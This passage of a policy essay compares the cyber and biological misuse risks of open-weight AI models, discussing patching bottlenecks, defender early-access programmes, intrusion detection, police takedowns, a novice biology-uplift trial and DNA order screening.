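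Faster releases alone therefore won't close the gap. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. The first measure is hard for open-source projects, whose contributors review each other's changes in public. Keeping all code secret would only help for a while. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can examine a finished Windows update and work out what changed. Ament and colleagues expect open models to gain this ability, though they haven't tested it.

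### Giving defenders the strong models first

The half-year gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the better closed models to find flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works on this principle, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Those companies maintain a lot of widely used software, so a small programme can protect many people. It does less for small volunteer-run projects or a hospital with its own old software. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, which Uren mentions, is meant to help open-source projects.

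Open models also help defenders, who can use them without applying for access. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported finding 2,436 flaws when it tested GLM-5.3 on real software, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. An estimate of marginal risk should subtract the harm that defenders prevent by finding and fixing flaws with an open model from the harm that attackers do with it, but nobody has a reliable figure for either.

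After a flaw is found, an attacker still has to build an exploit, as Epoch AI explains in its review of Mythos, and a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. If a project receives 60 valid reports a week and can repair 20, it will have 400 known but unrepaired flaws after ten weeks. More reports then add little protection, and each published fix helps attackers find the flaw in machines that nobody has updated yet. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that security emergency responders were strained in October. He takes this as a sign that the system was working, but it also suggests that human labour is becoming the bottleneck.

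Early access is most useful if the people who have it fix flaws as well as find them. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 in August can't exploit a flaw that a company found in April and fixed by June, but may be able to exploit one that is still unfixed.

### Catching the intruder

Intrusion detection is a defense against attacks that exploit flaws nobody fixed in time. It looks for an intruder's actions, such as a login from an unusual place or one machine suddenly contacting hundreds of others. It works against any attacker, including one using a model that no defender has tested.

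In the July breach of Hugging Face, AI agents moved through the company's servers over a weekend before the company detected them. A slow response allows more harm when the intruder is an AI agent, because agents can operate without breaks. Access controls that force an intruder to break in again at every stage give staff more time to respond.

Police can disrupt attacks at points further from the victim. Criminals depend on rented servers, networks of infected computers and buyers for what they steal. An AI model replaces none of these, so police can still put pressure on attackers whose model nobody can switch off. Uren reports that in June 2026 an international police operation called Endgame took down 106 servers and domains that criminals had used to spread malware. Such groups often recover. One came back within three months of an earlier raid and another within six. But rebuilding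 took them time and money, and the raids made criminals more suspicious of each other.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren concludes that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans, and more into securing their own and private systems. He is right that stronger defences help against every model, including those without guardrails. But delaying bad actors' access to dangerous models by some months is achievable, and it's worth doing while defenders are using the time to repair software. Uren is therefore too hasty in calling efforts to prevent that access unwinnable.

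### Why biology is different

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) states that leading AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern. The paper ends with nine predictions about how the first one might happen. Defences outside the model differ greatly between cyber and biological attacks.

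| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs besides the model | A computer and a connection | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| How quickly a failed attempt shows | Usually within seconds or minutes | Often after days or weeks, and the cause may be unclear |
| Cost of repeating a success | Close to nothing | New materials and work each time |
| Repair afterwards | An update, often within days | Treatment and vaccines, which can take months or longer |
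| Worst outcome | Severe disruption and loss | Mass death |

An open model can therefore complete much of a cyberattack itself, while in biology it can only advise the person doing the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks, some with leading AI models and some with internet search only. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

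The trial suggests that laboratory skill was still a real barrier in 2025. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because so few people in either group finished. It also used models from mid-2025, which open models have since overtaken in general ability. People with some training might gain more than novices, since they can already handle the equipment and need help mainly with planning and troubleshooting. For open models of late 2026, one can say only that knowledge alone isn't enough to do harm with biology, and that the gap between knowledge and practice is probably shrinking.

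That distance also gives other people chances to intervene. Many projects in modern biology start with an order for custom DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something matches, a specialist reviews the order and can refuse it. Like a payment cap, the screening doesn't depend on which model, if any, advised the customer. It applies to every route that involves buying DNA, which makes it more valuable than a safeguard in any single model.

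Screening has two gaps. The first is that it has mostly been voluntary, so customers can look for a company that doesn't screen, and companies that do screen lose business. The second is that it depends on knowing what a dangerous sequence looks like. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI-redesigned proteins could escape the screening software, then worked with its makers on an update that caught most of them. The update reached the companies that use the software. Governments could close the first gap by requiring every seller to screen, though this would cause honest researchers some delay and loss of privacy.

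A developer considering a release has reason to treat hacking and biology differently. In hacking, open models already offer real help, but defenders can repair much of the damage if they work quickly. In biology, the evidence of practical help is weaker, but a single success could kill many people, and no update would undo it. A developer could reasonably give defenders a head start and then publish a model that is good at finding software flaws, yet still withhold one that helps novices through laboratory work.
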